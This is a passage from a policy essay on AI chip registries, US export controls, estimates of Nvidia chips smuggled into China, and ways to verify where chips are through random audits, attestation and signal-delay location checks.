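Under the narrowest access rules, each government would see only the entries for its own territory, which it could demand by law anyway. Broader rules could let governments that had signed a treaty see everything, or let researchers apply for access, as they do for some US census data. Jones would make the whole registry public by default so that outsiders could spot suspicious entries, but warns that thieves might combine it with ship and flight tracking to find valuable shipments. The registry could make this harder by publishing its data late. Jones also warns that a state that saw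 a rival far ahead might rush to catch up.

The registry would depend on voluntary reports, and a company that keeps its chip total private, as Meta has, is unlikely to submit it to a public database. Restricting access would probably bring in more owners, but fewer people could then catch false entries.

### Why an owner might comply

A private registry can't fine anyone or search a building. Jones suggests that a treaty could require countries to make their companies register, and that national regulators could punish companies that don't. Both methods would depend on governments for the legal power that the registry lacks. Two other methods, cutting violators off from new chips and charging a refundable deposit, could in principle work through chip manufacturers alone.

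Cutting off future chip sales is the stronger threat. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, points out that AI chips are hard to stockpile because each generation is soon out of date, so a company that wants to stay competitive has to keep buying. A cloud provider that plans to order Nvidia's next three generations has a strong reason to answer a registry's questions if Nvidia makes that a condition of sale.

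The threat of refusing future sales works badly against a front company that a smuggler sets up for a single purchase, because the company never planned to place a second order. The threat also requires Nvidia to turn away paying customers. Nvidia might do that under government pressure or to head off stricter rules, but the registry couldn't force it to. If rival chipmakers agreed to refuse a customer, they might also violate competition law.

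### What the deposit would deter

Under the deposit scheme, the manufacturer would pay a deposit on each new chip, and the registry would return it in installments to whoever owns the chip at the time. Jones suggests 5% of the price, returned over five years. For a $40,000 chip, the deposit would be $2,000, and the owner would get back $400 a year. The manufacturer would presumably add the $2,000 to the price. The registry would check a random sample of entries and keep part of the deposit if an entry was wrong.

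An honest owner loses only the interest. At an interest rate of 8%, five yearly repayments of $400 are worth about $1,600 today, so complying costs roughly $400 a chip, or 1% of the price. A company building a cluster of 20,000 chips would tie up $40 million at first and lose about $8 million in interest. Amazon could easily afford that, but Jones worries that needing the extra capital would discourage startups and leave AI development to fewer companies.

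The deposit is a small expense for a smuggler. Even if the registry caught every diversion and kept the whole $2,000, the smuggler would profit at any resale price above $42,000, ignoring shipping and other costs. If a buyer in China paid $50,000 for the chip, a markup of 25%, the smuggler would make $10,000 on the resale, lose the $2,000 deposit and keep $8,000. After three years of installments, the smuggler would have only $800 of the deposit left to lose.

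The registry wouldn't catch every diversion, either. Suppose it checked a tenth of its entries before each yearly payment and kept the rest of the deposit whenever a chip was missing. A smuggler who diverted one chip but left it on the register under a Malaysian address would get back about $1,470 of the $2,000 on average. Large shipments are easier to catch. If a smuggler diverted 1,000 chips, the same check would almost certainly expose the scheme in the first year, and the registry could keep all $2 million, but at the same markup the smuggler would still profit by $8 million.

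A 25% deposit would eliminate the profit in this example, provided the registry caught the smuggler before returning any of the deposit. But it would cost honest owners about $2,000 a chip in lost interest, and deposits on the 20,000-chip cluster would tie up $200 million.

The deposit might be more useful for detecting missing chips. If nobody claims the $400 for a chip, the registry has a reason to ask the last known owner what happened to it. These checks would catch bankruptcies, forgotten sales and careless resellers, but not smugglers who claim the deposit.

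Jones argues that the scheme would be easier to start than a treaty because it needs agreement at only one stage of the supply chain. That is true, but a manufacturer that adopted it alone would raise its own prices by 5% while its competitors did not, so the first to join would need a reason to do so.

### Two private registries that work

Private bodies already run worldwide registries for aircraft and mobile phones. The Cape Town Convention, a 2001 treaty on financing mobile equipment, and its aircraft protocol set up an international registry of airframes, aircraft engines and helicopters. Aviareto, a company in Dublin, runs it under the supervision of the International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency. The registry records sales, leases and loans secured on this equipment, and identifies each item by its manufacturer's serial number. The parties must consent to an entry, and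 anyone can search the registry.

Aviareto can get lenders to register without inspecting aircraft because, under the treaty, a registered claim generally takes priority over an unregistered one, and an earlier registration over a later one. A bank that lent $50 million against an airliner but forgot to register its claim could lose out to another lender that registered later. The registry has a private operator, but its force comes from public law because national courts apply these priority rules.

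The mobile industry's device registry depends much less on law. Every mobile phone has a 15-digit number, the IMEI. The GSMA, the trade association of mobile network operators, allocates the first eight digits, which identify the model. When a customer reports a phone stolen, the operator can add its number to the GSMA's list, and other operators that use the list can refuse to connect it. Blocking makes the phone worth much less to the thief. Some thieves get around this by altering the number or sending the phone to a country whose operators don't use the list. An AI chip registry would also face forged identifiers and diversion.

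A private chip registry would also lack what makes the two existing registries work. No law makes a claim to an AI chip depend on a registry entry, and a chip in a private data center doesn't need anyone else's network. Governments could change the law so that a registered loan against a chip took priority over an unregistered one in court. Lenders would then insist on registration, but a smuggler who paid cash wouldn't need a lender. Chips that stopped working unless someone renewed their authorization would be closer to the phone system, but Ansari says that technology still needs research and development.

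### Other operators and the law behind them

Most other proposals for a chip registry give it legal force from the start. Convergence Analysis' *Evaluating an AI Chip Registration Policy*, published in April 2024, proposes that BIS run it. Registering chips at manufacture would require only two or three companies to cooperate, since Nvidia and AMD had over 95% of the market for high-end AI chips. Tracking later sales would be harder. American law already made companies report transfers of military technology, but there was no precedent for making, say, a Malaysian company report a sale to a Singaporean one.

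Convergence Analysis thought a private registry would require a drastic expansion of the foreign direct product rule and expected US allies to object. The rule has since grown to cover AI chips regardless of destination, which gives BIS some of the authority it would need. But the rule only requires a license for some sales, while a registry would require every owner to report every sale. BIS would also need more money to handle the reports, which normally takes an act of Congress.

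Sastry and colleagues would make the registry international and let auditors use it to establish who was liable for a diverted chip. They also ask how corrupt or oppressive officials might misuse the data, and want an answer before anyone sets up such a registry.

Belfield proposes a registry as the first phase of a "Secure Chips Agreement" among the United States and its allies, modeled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. At a minimum, Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta would report to the registry. Their reports would cover a large share of the chips that companies make and own, but would miss many of the resellers and smaller data centers through which smugglers can divert chips. In the second phase, the last recorded holder of a diverted chip would be responsible for it, which would give every company in the chain a reason to check its customers.

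The proposal most similar to OHGOOD is part of a plan for halting dangerous training runs worldwide. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) proposes that chipmakers report their production and sales to an international body, which would also track each chip as it changes hands. This body might have no formal power over governments. It would flag suspicious owners, and governments and suppliers would decide whether to cut them off from firmware updates, cloud services or even electricity. The paper cites Intelsat as an organization that tracks satellites without being a regulator. But Intelsat has operated its own satellites, so it is a weak precedent for making other owners report theirs.

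Scher and Thiergart have in mind an agreement between rivals such as the United States and China. Owners would register their chips and the chips' locations with a central regulator. Scher and Thiergart rate the feasibility of this as "high", meaning that they know of no major technical obstacle, and estimate that it would take less than a year to design and put in place. The estimate assumes political will like that in the United States after the September 11 attacks, but on a global scale. They call their assumptions very optimistic and have low confidence in most of their estimates.

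Ansari rates 20 mechanisms for governing AI hardware on a four-step scale (currently deployable, near-term, requires R&D, and speculative), choosing the more cautious rating where sources disagreed. Ansari rates a chip registry as near-term, which means it needs engineering work but no fundamental research. Both this assessment and Scher and Thiergart's suggest that somebody could build the database fairly soon. But neither shows whether a private operator could get owners to supply the data, because Scher and Thiergart assume the political will and Ansari rates only technical readiness.

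| Proposal | Who keeps the records | What makes companies report |
|---|---|---|
| Jones | International non-profit | Deposits and access to new chips, with laws or a treaty if governments agree |
| Convergence Analysis | BIS | US law |
| Sastry and colleagues | An international registry, operator left open | Legal duties on producers, sellers and resellers |
| Belfield | The United States and its allies | Rules in the member states |
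| Al Ramiah and colleagues | International technical body | Pressure from governments and suppliers |
| Scher and Thiergart | Central regulator | An agreement between states |

### Danger from small actors

All these registries concentrate on large owners, but one commenter thinks the danger will soon come from smaller ones. Even if every large training run stopped today, the commenter argues, algorithms and hardware would keep improving. Within ten years, training an AI that can improve itself would become possible in small private data centers, then on home servers and finally on ordinary personal computers. Governments that relied on controlling compute would have to watch ever smaller owners, and might end up confiscating people's computers.

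Jones replies that individuals probably won't be able to train dangerously misaligned models before large companies do. The disagreement is mostly about how likely someone is to discover a trick that makes training drastically cheaper. If nobody does, a registry could still be useful during the years when only large owners can build the most dangerous systems. Sastry and colleagues suggest using the largest clusters during such a period to work on defenses against cyberattacks and biological threats before small users catch up.

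Small owners can also pool their chips. Ansari notes that startups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters on computers spread across continents, using ordinary internet connections. Several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each might share a much larger training run, so Scher and Thiergart think inspectors may have to monitor fairly small data centers. A registry could add up the chips that one company owns in different places, but it wouldn't reveal that ten companies were working together.

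Jones concedes more on deliberate misuse. Someone could take a model that a large company has released and fine-tune it (train it a little further) for a harmful purpose. That takes far fewer chips than building the model did, perhaps too few to show up in any registry. Jones thinks compute governance can do little about this, except perhaps by stopping large companies from releasing the weights of such models.

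## What export controls have stopped and what has got through

China has much less AI compute than its companies want, and smugglers have supplied a good part of what it has. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smuggled chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s had reached China by the end of 2025. That is about 3% of the world's AI compute and a third of China's, which puts China's total at just under 2 million H100-equivalents, roughly a tenth of the world's. Without smuggling, its share would have been closer to 6%.

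### The gap in compute

License applications give some idea of how many chips Chinese companies would have bought without export controls. Between December 2025 and May 2026, companies asked for permission to send 3.4 million advanced chips to China, according to The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China*. The main Nvidia chip was the H200, which has more memory than an H100 but does arithmetic at the same speed. Six months of requests therefore came to more compute than China had in total. Real demand was probably lower, because buyers who expect BIS to cut their orders have a reason to request more than they want.

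The gap is also visible at single sites. In November 2026 Epoch AI compared Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, with Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. The first three rows below come from Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* and *Colossus 2*, and the last two are calculated from them by division.

| | Horinger | Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute (H100-equivalents) | 81,000 | 1,112,000 |
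| Power for computing equipment | 170 MW | 946 MW |
| Estimated cost | $6.4 billion | $35.8 billion |
| H100-equivalents per megawatt | about 480 | about 1,180 |
| Cost per H100-equivalent | about $79,000 | about $32,000 |

Horinger has 18% of Colossus 2's power but only 7% of its compute, because Huawei's chips do less work with the same electricity. Its compute also cost about two and a half times as much per unit. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* explains how Epoch AI estimated the Horinger figures. Epoch AI measured the site's cooling equipment in satellite images, calculated how much heat it could remove, and inferred the power supply from that. Estimates based on the substation and backup generators were roughly similar. The chip count is less certain, because Epoch AI estimated it from Huawei's sales.

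China isn't short of buildings or electricity. Világgazdaság's *Kína elképesztő tempót diktál az AI-versenyben* (2026), drawing on the Financial Times and the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that China has 24 gigawatts of working data center capacity, compared with 56 in the United States. It also reports that China has announced or started building about 50 gigawatts more. A new Chinese data center typically takes 12 to 18 months to build, about six months less than an American one.

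Chinese developers have shown a preference for foreign chips. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, reports that of 22 notable AI models developed entirely in China by 2025 and whose hardware is known, only two were trained on Chinese chips. In January 2026, eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* described Chinese technology leaders playing down expectations that they would soon overtake the United States.

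China is much closer to the United States in AI models than in hardware. A study by the Institute for Progress, a think tank that wants tighter controls, estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much compute for training AI as China, but that China's leading models trail by only about six and a half months. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* reports that the institute attributes much of this to distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the output of a larger one, possibly a competitor's. Export controls on chips don't prevent this. They may have more effect on how many copies of a model Chinese companies can run, and how many experiments they can do, than on how good their best model is.

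### Estimating the number of smuggled chips

The most widely quoted figure for smuggling, about 140,000 chips in 2024, is the median of a CNAS estimate that ranges from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. CNAS modeled smuggling into China by small shell companies that buy from resellers in other countries, and by front companies that operate as cloud providers, order in bulk and send some of the chips on. It guessed how many companies of each kind there were and how many chips each one shipped, using press reports where it could, and ran the calculation many times with different guesses.

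CNAS also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 57 listings for servers with controlled chips and 75 for individual cards. The listings that stated how much stock the seller had averaged about 1,200 chips for servers and 400 for cards. If the other listings had as much stock on average, the total would be around 100,000 chips, with 68,400 in servers and 30,000 on individual cards. Some of the listings were probably fake, and the largest deals probably never appeared online, so CNAS treats the search mainly as evidence that a market exists.

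Epoch AI estimated the amount of smuggled compute in two ways. For the first, it took the public allegations of diversion from 2024 and 2025, which cover about 282,000 H100-equivalents, discounted them for claims that might be false or chips that might never have reached China, and then scaled the result up for undetected smuggling. This gave a median of 530,000. For the second, it multiplied the likely number of black-market sellers in China by their likely sales and got 700,000. Combining the two produced the estimate of 660,000, with a 90% chance that the true figure lies between 290,000 and 1.6 million. At the top of that range, most of China's AI compute would be smuggled.

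The share of smuggling that is detected is the hardest number to estimate. Epoch AI's median is 25%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, but nobody knows whether chip smugglers are caught as often as tax evaders. The calculation for the Chinese end also follows CNAS's method and uses several of its numbers, so the two studies agree partly because they share assumptions. Together they are strong evidence that at least tens of thousands of chips are smuggled each year, but they can't establish whether BIS misses half of the smuggling or nine-tenths.

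Export controls that fail to stop a shipment can still act as a tax if they make smuggled chips more expensive. A Chinese buyer who pays double gets half as many chips for the same money. Sources disagree about how much more smuggled chips cost. Press reports that CNAS collected suggest that in 2024 they cost little more than legal ones in the United States and arrived within weeks. Epoch AI thinks resale prices could be 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's.

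Tighter export controls can increase smuggling. Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, to comply with earlier controls, and China imported almost $18 billion worth before the United States restricted it in April 2025. Smugglers had then brought in more than $1 billion of AI chips by July, according to the Financial Times. Losing the legal supply gave buyers a new reason to buy smuggled chips, although they most wanted Nvidia's much faster B200.

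### The cases behind the estimates

Two cases make up nearly 90% of the compute on Epoch AI's list of allegations. Prosecutors have brought charges in one, over servers from the American company Supermicro. The other, involving the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed, is still under investigation.

The evidence is firmer in a smaller case from Texas. In 2025, federal investigators there broke up a ring that allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels on shipments with those of a fake company, according to The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology*. Hao Global, a Texas company, pleaded guilty, and Epoch AI believes, based on the plea deal, that 1,776 H100s reached China. Those chips account for a little over half a percent of the compute on Epoch's list.

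In a far larger case, prosecutors in 2026 charged three people affiliated with Supermicro with conspiring to smuggle servers containing Nvidia chips to China. They allege that $2.5 billion worth of servers went to a company that was only passing them on, that the company couldn't have stored or used so many, and that brokers sent most of them to China. The indictment says explicitly that $510 million worth reached China in April and May 2025. Epoch AI therefore counts between $1.25 billion and the full $2.5 billion as smuggled to China. These are still allegations, but they are better evidence than an anonymous broker's account because prosecutors have to be ready to defend an indictment in court.

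Shilov, citing a New York Times investigation, reports in *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI* that Megaspeed began in 2023 as the offshore unit of 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud company. If a Chinese company still controlled Megaspeed, Nvidia would have needed a license to sell it advanced chips anywhere in the world, so the legality of billions of dollars in sales could depend on who ultimately owned it. Nvidia denied that Megaspeed had ties to China.

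Bloomberg later reported, in passages that Epoch AI quotes, that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, but that Nvidia had counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 or so might be in China, in storage, or in data centers that Nvidia didn't visit, so Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that Megaspeed diverted none.

The US Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025, and inspected Megaspeed with Singaporean officials the following month, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list in June 2025. The Justice Department took over the criminal part of the investigation. Singapore questioned Megaspeed's chief executive but didn't find enough evidence to charge her.

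BIS added Megaspeed to the Entity List only on November 23, 2026, about 17 months after Nvidia had stopped selling to it and when the company was already front-page news. BIS cited the risk of diversion, which is a lower standard than proof that diversion took place (Raj, *Explained*). Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. When the Commerce and Justice departments described their investigation in November, they announced no charges against the company (Business Today, *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*). They said 17 people had faced charges in six other chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration.

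The methods in these cases are simple. Smugglers buy through shell companies, resell through a third country and put false labels on the boxes. Chinese sellers told reporters they had described shipments as tea or toys, according to CNAS. A license check at the point of sale covers the buyer's papers, the part of each scheme that smugglers prepare most carefully.

### Chips that went with permission

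Smuggled chips are easy to confuse with chips that BIS allowed companies to sell. Under its case-by-case policy for the H200 and similar chips, BIS approved shipments of 879,000 chips to Chinese buyers between December 2025 and May 2026. Measured in H100-equivalents, that is more computing power than Epoch AI's central estimate for all chips smuggled from the start of the controls to the end of 2025.

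Tencent got permission to buy all the chips it had asked for (150,000), as did Baidu (43,000) and the carmaker BYD (4,000). Alibaba got 75,000 of the roughly 950,000 it wanted, according to Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants*. All four companies are now on a Pentagon list of firms it links to the Chinese military. Only Tencent was on the list when BIS approved the sales, though the Pentagon briefly added the other three in February before withdrawing them.

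In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that "very few shipments" of the approved chips had taken place, Forkast reports. Sales then picked up, and Nvidia took in $2.4 billion from licensed chips for China in the quarter that ended on October 25. In November it stopped shipping them, without giving a reason, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*.

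The Chinese government was also holding chips back. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*, Reuters reported that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter mainland China, while several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. The Hong Kong figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Even at $20,000 apiece, 600,000 chips would cost $12 billion, five times what Nvidia reported for the quarter. Either the figure is too high or Nvidia had yet to record most of those chips as sales. Nobody outside the companies and the two governments can tell which, even for licensed chips.

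### How many people BIS has to check

BIS has fewer than 200 special agents to investigate violations of all its export rules, which cover far more than chips. The conservative site RedState cites this figure from The Atlantic in *New Revelations About Lutnick's Security Detail Put Commerce's Priorities Under Scrutiny* (2026). RedState also reports that three or four agents at a time had been guarding the Secretary of Commerce. The department said the assignments were temporary and that the secretary had received serious threats.

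Even fewer officials can inspect a data center abroad. BIS had 25 export control officers stationed in other countries when it drew up its 2027 budget request, and it wants more than 65, according to Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides*. In 2025 CNAS found that a single officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. That region includes four of the five countries where BIS now sees the greatest risk of diversion. Chinese law and an agreement between the US and China restrict what BIS can investigate inside China. Selling controlled chips isn't illegal there, so smugglers can sell them fairly openly once they're across the border.

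CNAS estimates that smugglers in three reported cases made about $140 million, more than twice the $55 million that BIS spent on enforcement in 2024. BIS's enforcement funding has since risen to $122 million, and the administration has asked Congress for $301 million and 370 more enforcement staff. Kessler told Congress in July 2026 that investigators had more leads than they could handle, according to Mondaq's *Export Controls Are Entering A New Era*.

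The bureau has also lost 101 employees since 2024, or 19% of its staff, according to a Bloomberg analysis cited in Tom's Hardware's *US export control agency has lost nearly a fifth of its licensing*. Its funded positions had grown from 403 in 2013 to 585 in 2024, according to GAO, Congress's auditor. With fewer people to review applications, chipmakers were waiting months for an answer. The November 2026 rule adds to that queue by requiring more licenses.

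BIS points to its fines as a sign of progress. They rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, and by July 2026 had already doubled. But the totals depend on a few large settlements, such as the one with Applied Materials, that didn't concern AI chips. A better measure would be how often BIS inspects a foreign data center and finds the chips it expected. On November 20, 2026, the Commerce Department's inspector general began reviewing how BIS oversees AI chips.

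### Do the controls help Huawei?

Jensen Huang has argued for years that export controls defeat their own purpose. He says Chinese companies that can buy from Nvidia will build their products around American technology and come to depend on it, while cutting them off gives Chinese chipmakers a large market to themselves and a strong incentive to improve. The argument may be right even though Nvidia has an obvious interest in it, since Huang values the Chinese AI market at $50 billion.

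Some of what Huang predicted has happened. Heffernan's *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two* cites a Reuters report that Beijing has told new state-funded data centers to use only Chinese AI chips. Data centers that choose Chinese chips can also get lower taxes and cheaper power and water. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* finds that Chinese chips already run popular models and are beginning to train them. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that claim is technically plausible. By May 2026 Huang was saying Nvidia had "largely conceded" China.

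Supporters of the controls reply that Huawei can't make nearly enough chips to replace Nvidia's. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, up from 800,000 the year before. Because these chips are weaker than Nvidia's, they amount to only 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. The Institute for Progress puts Chinese production at 1 to 2% of American production.

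The main obstacle is high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that sits next to the processor and feeds it data. Huawei's leading chip in 2025 used processors made by TSMC and memory from South Korea, much of it stockpiled or smuggled. Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out in 2026. If Huawei then had only Chinese memory, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even smuggling ten times as much memory as China makes would raise Huawei's output to only about 11% of Nvidia's in 2028.

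A weaker claim on this side comes from the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which states that a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would still leave it below half of Nvidia's. By Epoch AI's figures, a 26-fold increase would match everything Nvidia ships in 2026, so the council must be starting from a much lower estimate of Huawei's output. The council's warning about licensed sales is easier to defend. It calculates that three million H200s would give China more compute than it could produce itself before 2028 or 2029.

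The AI developer Z.ai has finished a one-gigawatt data center that uses only Chinese chips and has switched part of it on, according to Tom's Hardware's *Z.ai powers up 1GW AI data center built entirely on Chinese chips*, which relays a single-source Bloomberg story. At Horinger's ratio of compute to power, filling the site would take about 480,000 H100-equivalents, more than half of Huawei's expected output for 2026. If Huawei is the supplier, the site probably won't be full for some time.

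Huang's argument is about who will buy Huawei's chips, but Huawei's problem for now is supply, because Chinese factories can't keep up with the orders they already have. Letting Nvidia sell more chips to China would therefore take few sales from Huawei in the next year or two, and it would give Chinese developers a lot more compute. The controls on chipmaking machines make Huawei's supply problem worse.

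Huang's argument is stronger over the longer run. A memory maker will invest more readily if it knows that its customers can't switch back to Nvidia. Epoch AI notes that Huawei's software is much less mature than Nvidia's, but developers who have to use it will find the faults and help fix them. Production estimates don't reflect this kind of improvement until years later.

Selling more chips to China now may not restore its dependence on Nvidia. China already wanted to be self-sufficient in chips before 2022, and it has restricted H200 imports that Washington was willing to allow. The controls may well have hardened that policy, but Beijing could continue it whatever the United States does next. The case for lifting the controls is therefore weaker now than the original case against imposing them.

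### What perfect enforcement would miss

Even if BIS had enough agents to catch every smuggler, its export rules would not cover the largest AI data center in the world, Colossus 2. Its chips are in Tennessee and belong to an American company, SpaceXAI, which shares them with two other American developers, Anthropic and Cursor. Nobody needs an export license to buy chips for Colossus 2 or to train a model there, however dangerous the model might be. A German company training a model on its own H100s in Frankfurt is in much the same position.

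The other gap is chips made without American technology, which the foreign direct product rule doesn't cover. For now almost no such chips exist, because even Chinese factories depend on foreign machines, and Epoch AI doubts that China will have its own advanced lithography machines before 2030. Huawei is working on a way to stack layers of circuits, which would let it get more from older machines, and plans to use it in an AI chip in 2030. If China builds its own complete supply chain, Huawei could sell chips to a data center in Malaysia without asking BIS, and no American company would have a record of the sale.

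## How a registry could be checked against the chips themselves

A registry entry is only a claim that a certain company has a certain chip, usually at a certain address. The claim may be false from the start, or become false when the chip moves. An inspector can test it by asking to see the chip, and newer methods test it over a network. All of these checks cover only registered chips, so their value depends on how many of the world's chips are registered.

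### Chips the registry would miss

Suppose a private registry had opened on January 1, 2026, and Nvidia had entered every AI chip it made from then on. Epoch AI estimates that the industry had already sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, and that Nvidia would ship about 23 million more during the year. By the end of 2026, the registry would have covered about half of that combined total. Its share of all AI compute would have been lower, because Google and other companies were adding chips too. The share would rise in later years as new chips came to outnumber the old ones.

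Some chipmakers would stay out of the registry. Huawei, for example, has little reason to report to a body that depends on American companies. Its expected output for 2026 is less than 4% of Nvidia's, so its absence would hardly matter to a registry meant to catch the diversion of American chips, but it would matter much more to one meant to show who can train the most dangerous models. If Google took part, no buyer could confirm what it reported about the many TPUs it uses in its own data centers.

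Owners who never register are easier to deal with if the manufacturer registers each chip before selling it. If a later buyer doesn't report getting a chip, it stays listed under its last known owner. An auditor can discover that the entry is wrong and ask that owner where the chip went.

Chips sold before the registry opened have no entry. Scher and Thiergart propose sending inspectors to count the chips already in data centers and installing security cameras to check that they stay there. Inspectors could start immediately, but only where the owner or the government lets them in.

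### Random audits

Suppose an auditor picks *n* chips at random from the registry and asks to see each one. If a fraction *f* of the registered chips is missing, each pick has a chance of 1 − *f* of landing on a chip that is present. The chance that every pick does so is (1 − *f*)^*n*, so the chance of finding at least one missing chip is:

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

If 1% of the chips are missing, an auditor who checks a sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip. That chance depends heavily on the fraction missing but hardly on the size of the registry, as long as the registry is much larger than the sample. Checking 300 chips works about as well for a registry of 10 million as for one of 100,000.

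| Share of registered chips missing | Checks needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

A single worldwide sample is a poor way to catch one smuggler. In a registry of 16 million chips, the 1,776 H100s from the Texas case would be about 0.01% of the total, and an auditor would need about 27,000 checks to be reasonably sure of hitting one. Sampling each large owner's chips separately works far better. Megaspeed reportedly imported at least 136,000 chips, of which Nvidia had counted about 86,000. If an auditor had drawn ten serial numbers at random from a full list of those imports, there would have been a 99% chance of including at least one chip Nvidia hadn't counted.

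The formula assumes that the auditor can pick individual chips anywhere, but inspectors would rather check many chips in one building. Suppose 1% of the chips are missing, and all of them should be in the same data center, one of a hundred of equal size. An inspector who checks 100 chips in each of three data centers still samples 300 chips, but has only a 3% chance of visiting the right building.

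Chips also go missing for innocent reasons. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing center, which had to replace about 0.45% of them a year. If an honest owner updated its entries only once a year, up to 0.45% of them could be out of date, and a sample of 300 would have roughly a 74% chance of including at least one. An auditor who treated every missing chip as smuggled would accuse many honest companies, so it would be better to ask for the repair records first.

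Avellar and Grunewald also suggest having owners send chips to the inspector. BIS would pick serial numbers at random from a central registry and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office. Meeting the short deadline is evidence that the chip was already in the country. BIS could lend the owner a replacement, and data centers already swap out faulty chips. Nobody has yet used this method to enforce export controls, and the receiving offices would need secure storage and trained staff. A private registry could presumably hire testing laboratories instead of using government offices.

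No audit of this kind can reveal a chip that was never registered, because the auditor draws the sample from the registry. If a company registers 1,000 chips and hides another 5,000, *f* can be zero, and even a check of every entry will find nothing wrong. Accountants have the same problem when they check a warehouse, so they also take items off the shelf and look for them in the books. An inspector inside a data center could do the same with the serial numbers on the racks, but would still miss chips in buildings the inspector doesn't know about.

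Avellar and Grunewald note that the International Atomic Energy Agency once relied heavily on routine inspections of individual facilities, which contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret weapons program in the late 1980s and early 1990s. The agency has since drawn on much broader information about each country's capabilities. A chip registry would likewise need outside evidence, such as chipmakers' production totals. Ansari points to customs data, which researchers have used to identify countries that goods pass through on the way to a forbidden destination.

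### Attestation

An inspector can use attestation to check the chip itself, rather than just the serial number on its label. In attestation, the chip signs a random number with its secret key.

Nvidia built this into the H100 for customers who wanted to protect their data from the companies hosting it. According to Ansari, the factory fuses the key into the chip, the chip verifies its own firmware (its built-in control software) when it starts, and a protected part of the server's main processor checks the resulting report. Nvidia also runs an online service that compares these reports with reference values for the correct firmware.

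A valid attestation reply shows that a genuine chip with that identity is switched on and connected to a network. Because the exchange is automatic, a registry could check every registered chip daily instead of a sample. But attestation doesn't show where the chip is, who owns the company that holds it, or what the chip is computing.

A chip that hasn't been installed can't reply to a registry's checks. By Epoch AI's estimates, about 4 million H100-equivalents, a fifth of all those sold by the end of 2025, were not yet running. A registry would have to set a deadline for each chip's first reply, perhaps a few months after the sale. Until then, it couldn't distinguish a chip waiting for installation from one on its way to China.

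Scher and Thiergart think the main security problem with remote checks is protecting the chip's secret key. Some researchers are therefore trying to recognize a chip by its physical characteristics. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel (2026) propose measuring each chip's fingerprint before it is sold and asking for the same measurement later. They re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy, though only in small-scale tests.

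In *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, Alpay and Alpay (2026) built a fingerprint from tiny differences in how long each part of a chip takes to read memory. The fingerprint barely changed during six hours at full load, and it distinguished two chips perfectly. But those chips were different models, with different numbers of processing units. A registry would need to tell apart hundreds of thousands of chips of the same model, which is much harder, and the paper relies on earlier work by others for that.

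### Location from signal delay

GPS would seem the obvious way to locate a chip, but its signals don't pass reliably through data center walls. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, also rejects it as too insecure. The institute prefers to measure how long a chip takes to reply to a server whose position is known. No signal travels faster than light, so the reply sets an upper limit on the distance:

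distance ≤ speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

Shenzhen is about 2,500 km from Kuala Lumpur, so a signal from a server in Kuala Lumpur to a chip in Shenzhen and back has to travel about 5,000 km. Light takes about 17 milliseconds to cover that distance at 300,000 km a second, so the chip cannot reply any sooner, however good its connection is. In optical fiber, where light moves at about two-thirds of that speed, the round trip takes about 25 milliseconds.

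Suppose the registry lists a chip in Kuala Lumpur, and a server there gets a signed reply from the chip after 5 milliseconds. The chip must be within 750 km of the server, which rules out all of China but not Singapore, about 300 km away.

A reply after 40 milliseconds is harder to interpret, because the chip could be anywhere within 6,000 km, including in Shenzhen or in a Malaysian data center with a slow connection. Alpay and Alpay call this one-sided evidence, since a quick reply shows that the chip is near the server but a slow one doesn't show that it is far away. The test can clear an honest owner, and although a slow reply doesn't prove dishonesty, it gives the registry a reason to ask for an inspection.

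With several servers, the registry can draw a circle around each one and look for the chip where the circles overlap. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes this method as triangulation.

### Why delay is a blurry measure of distance

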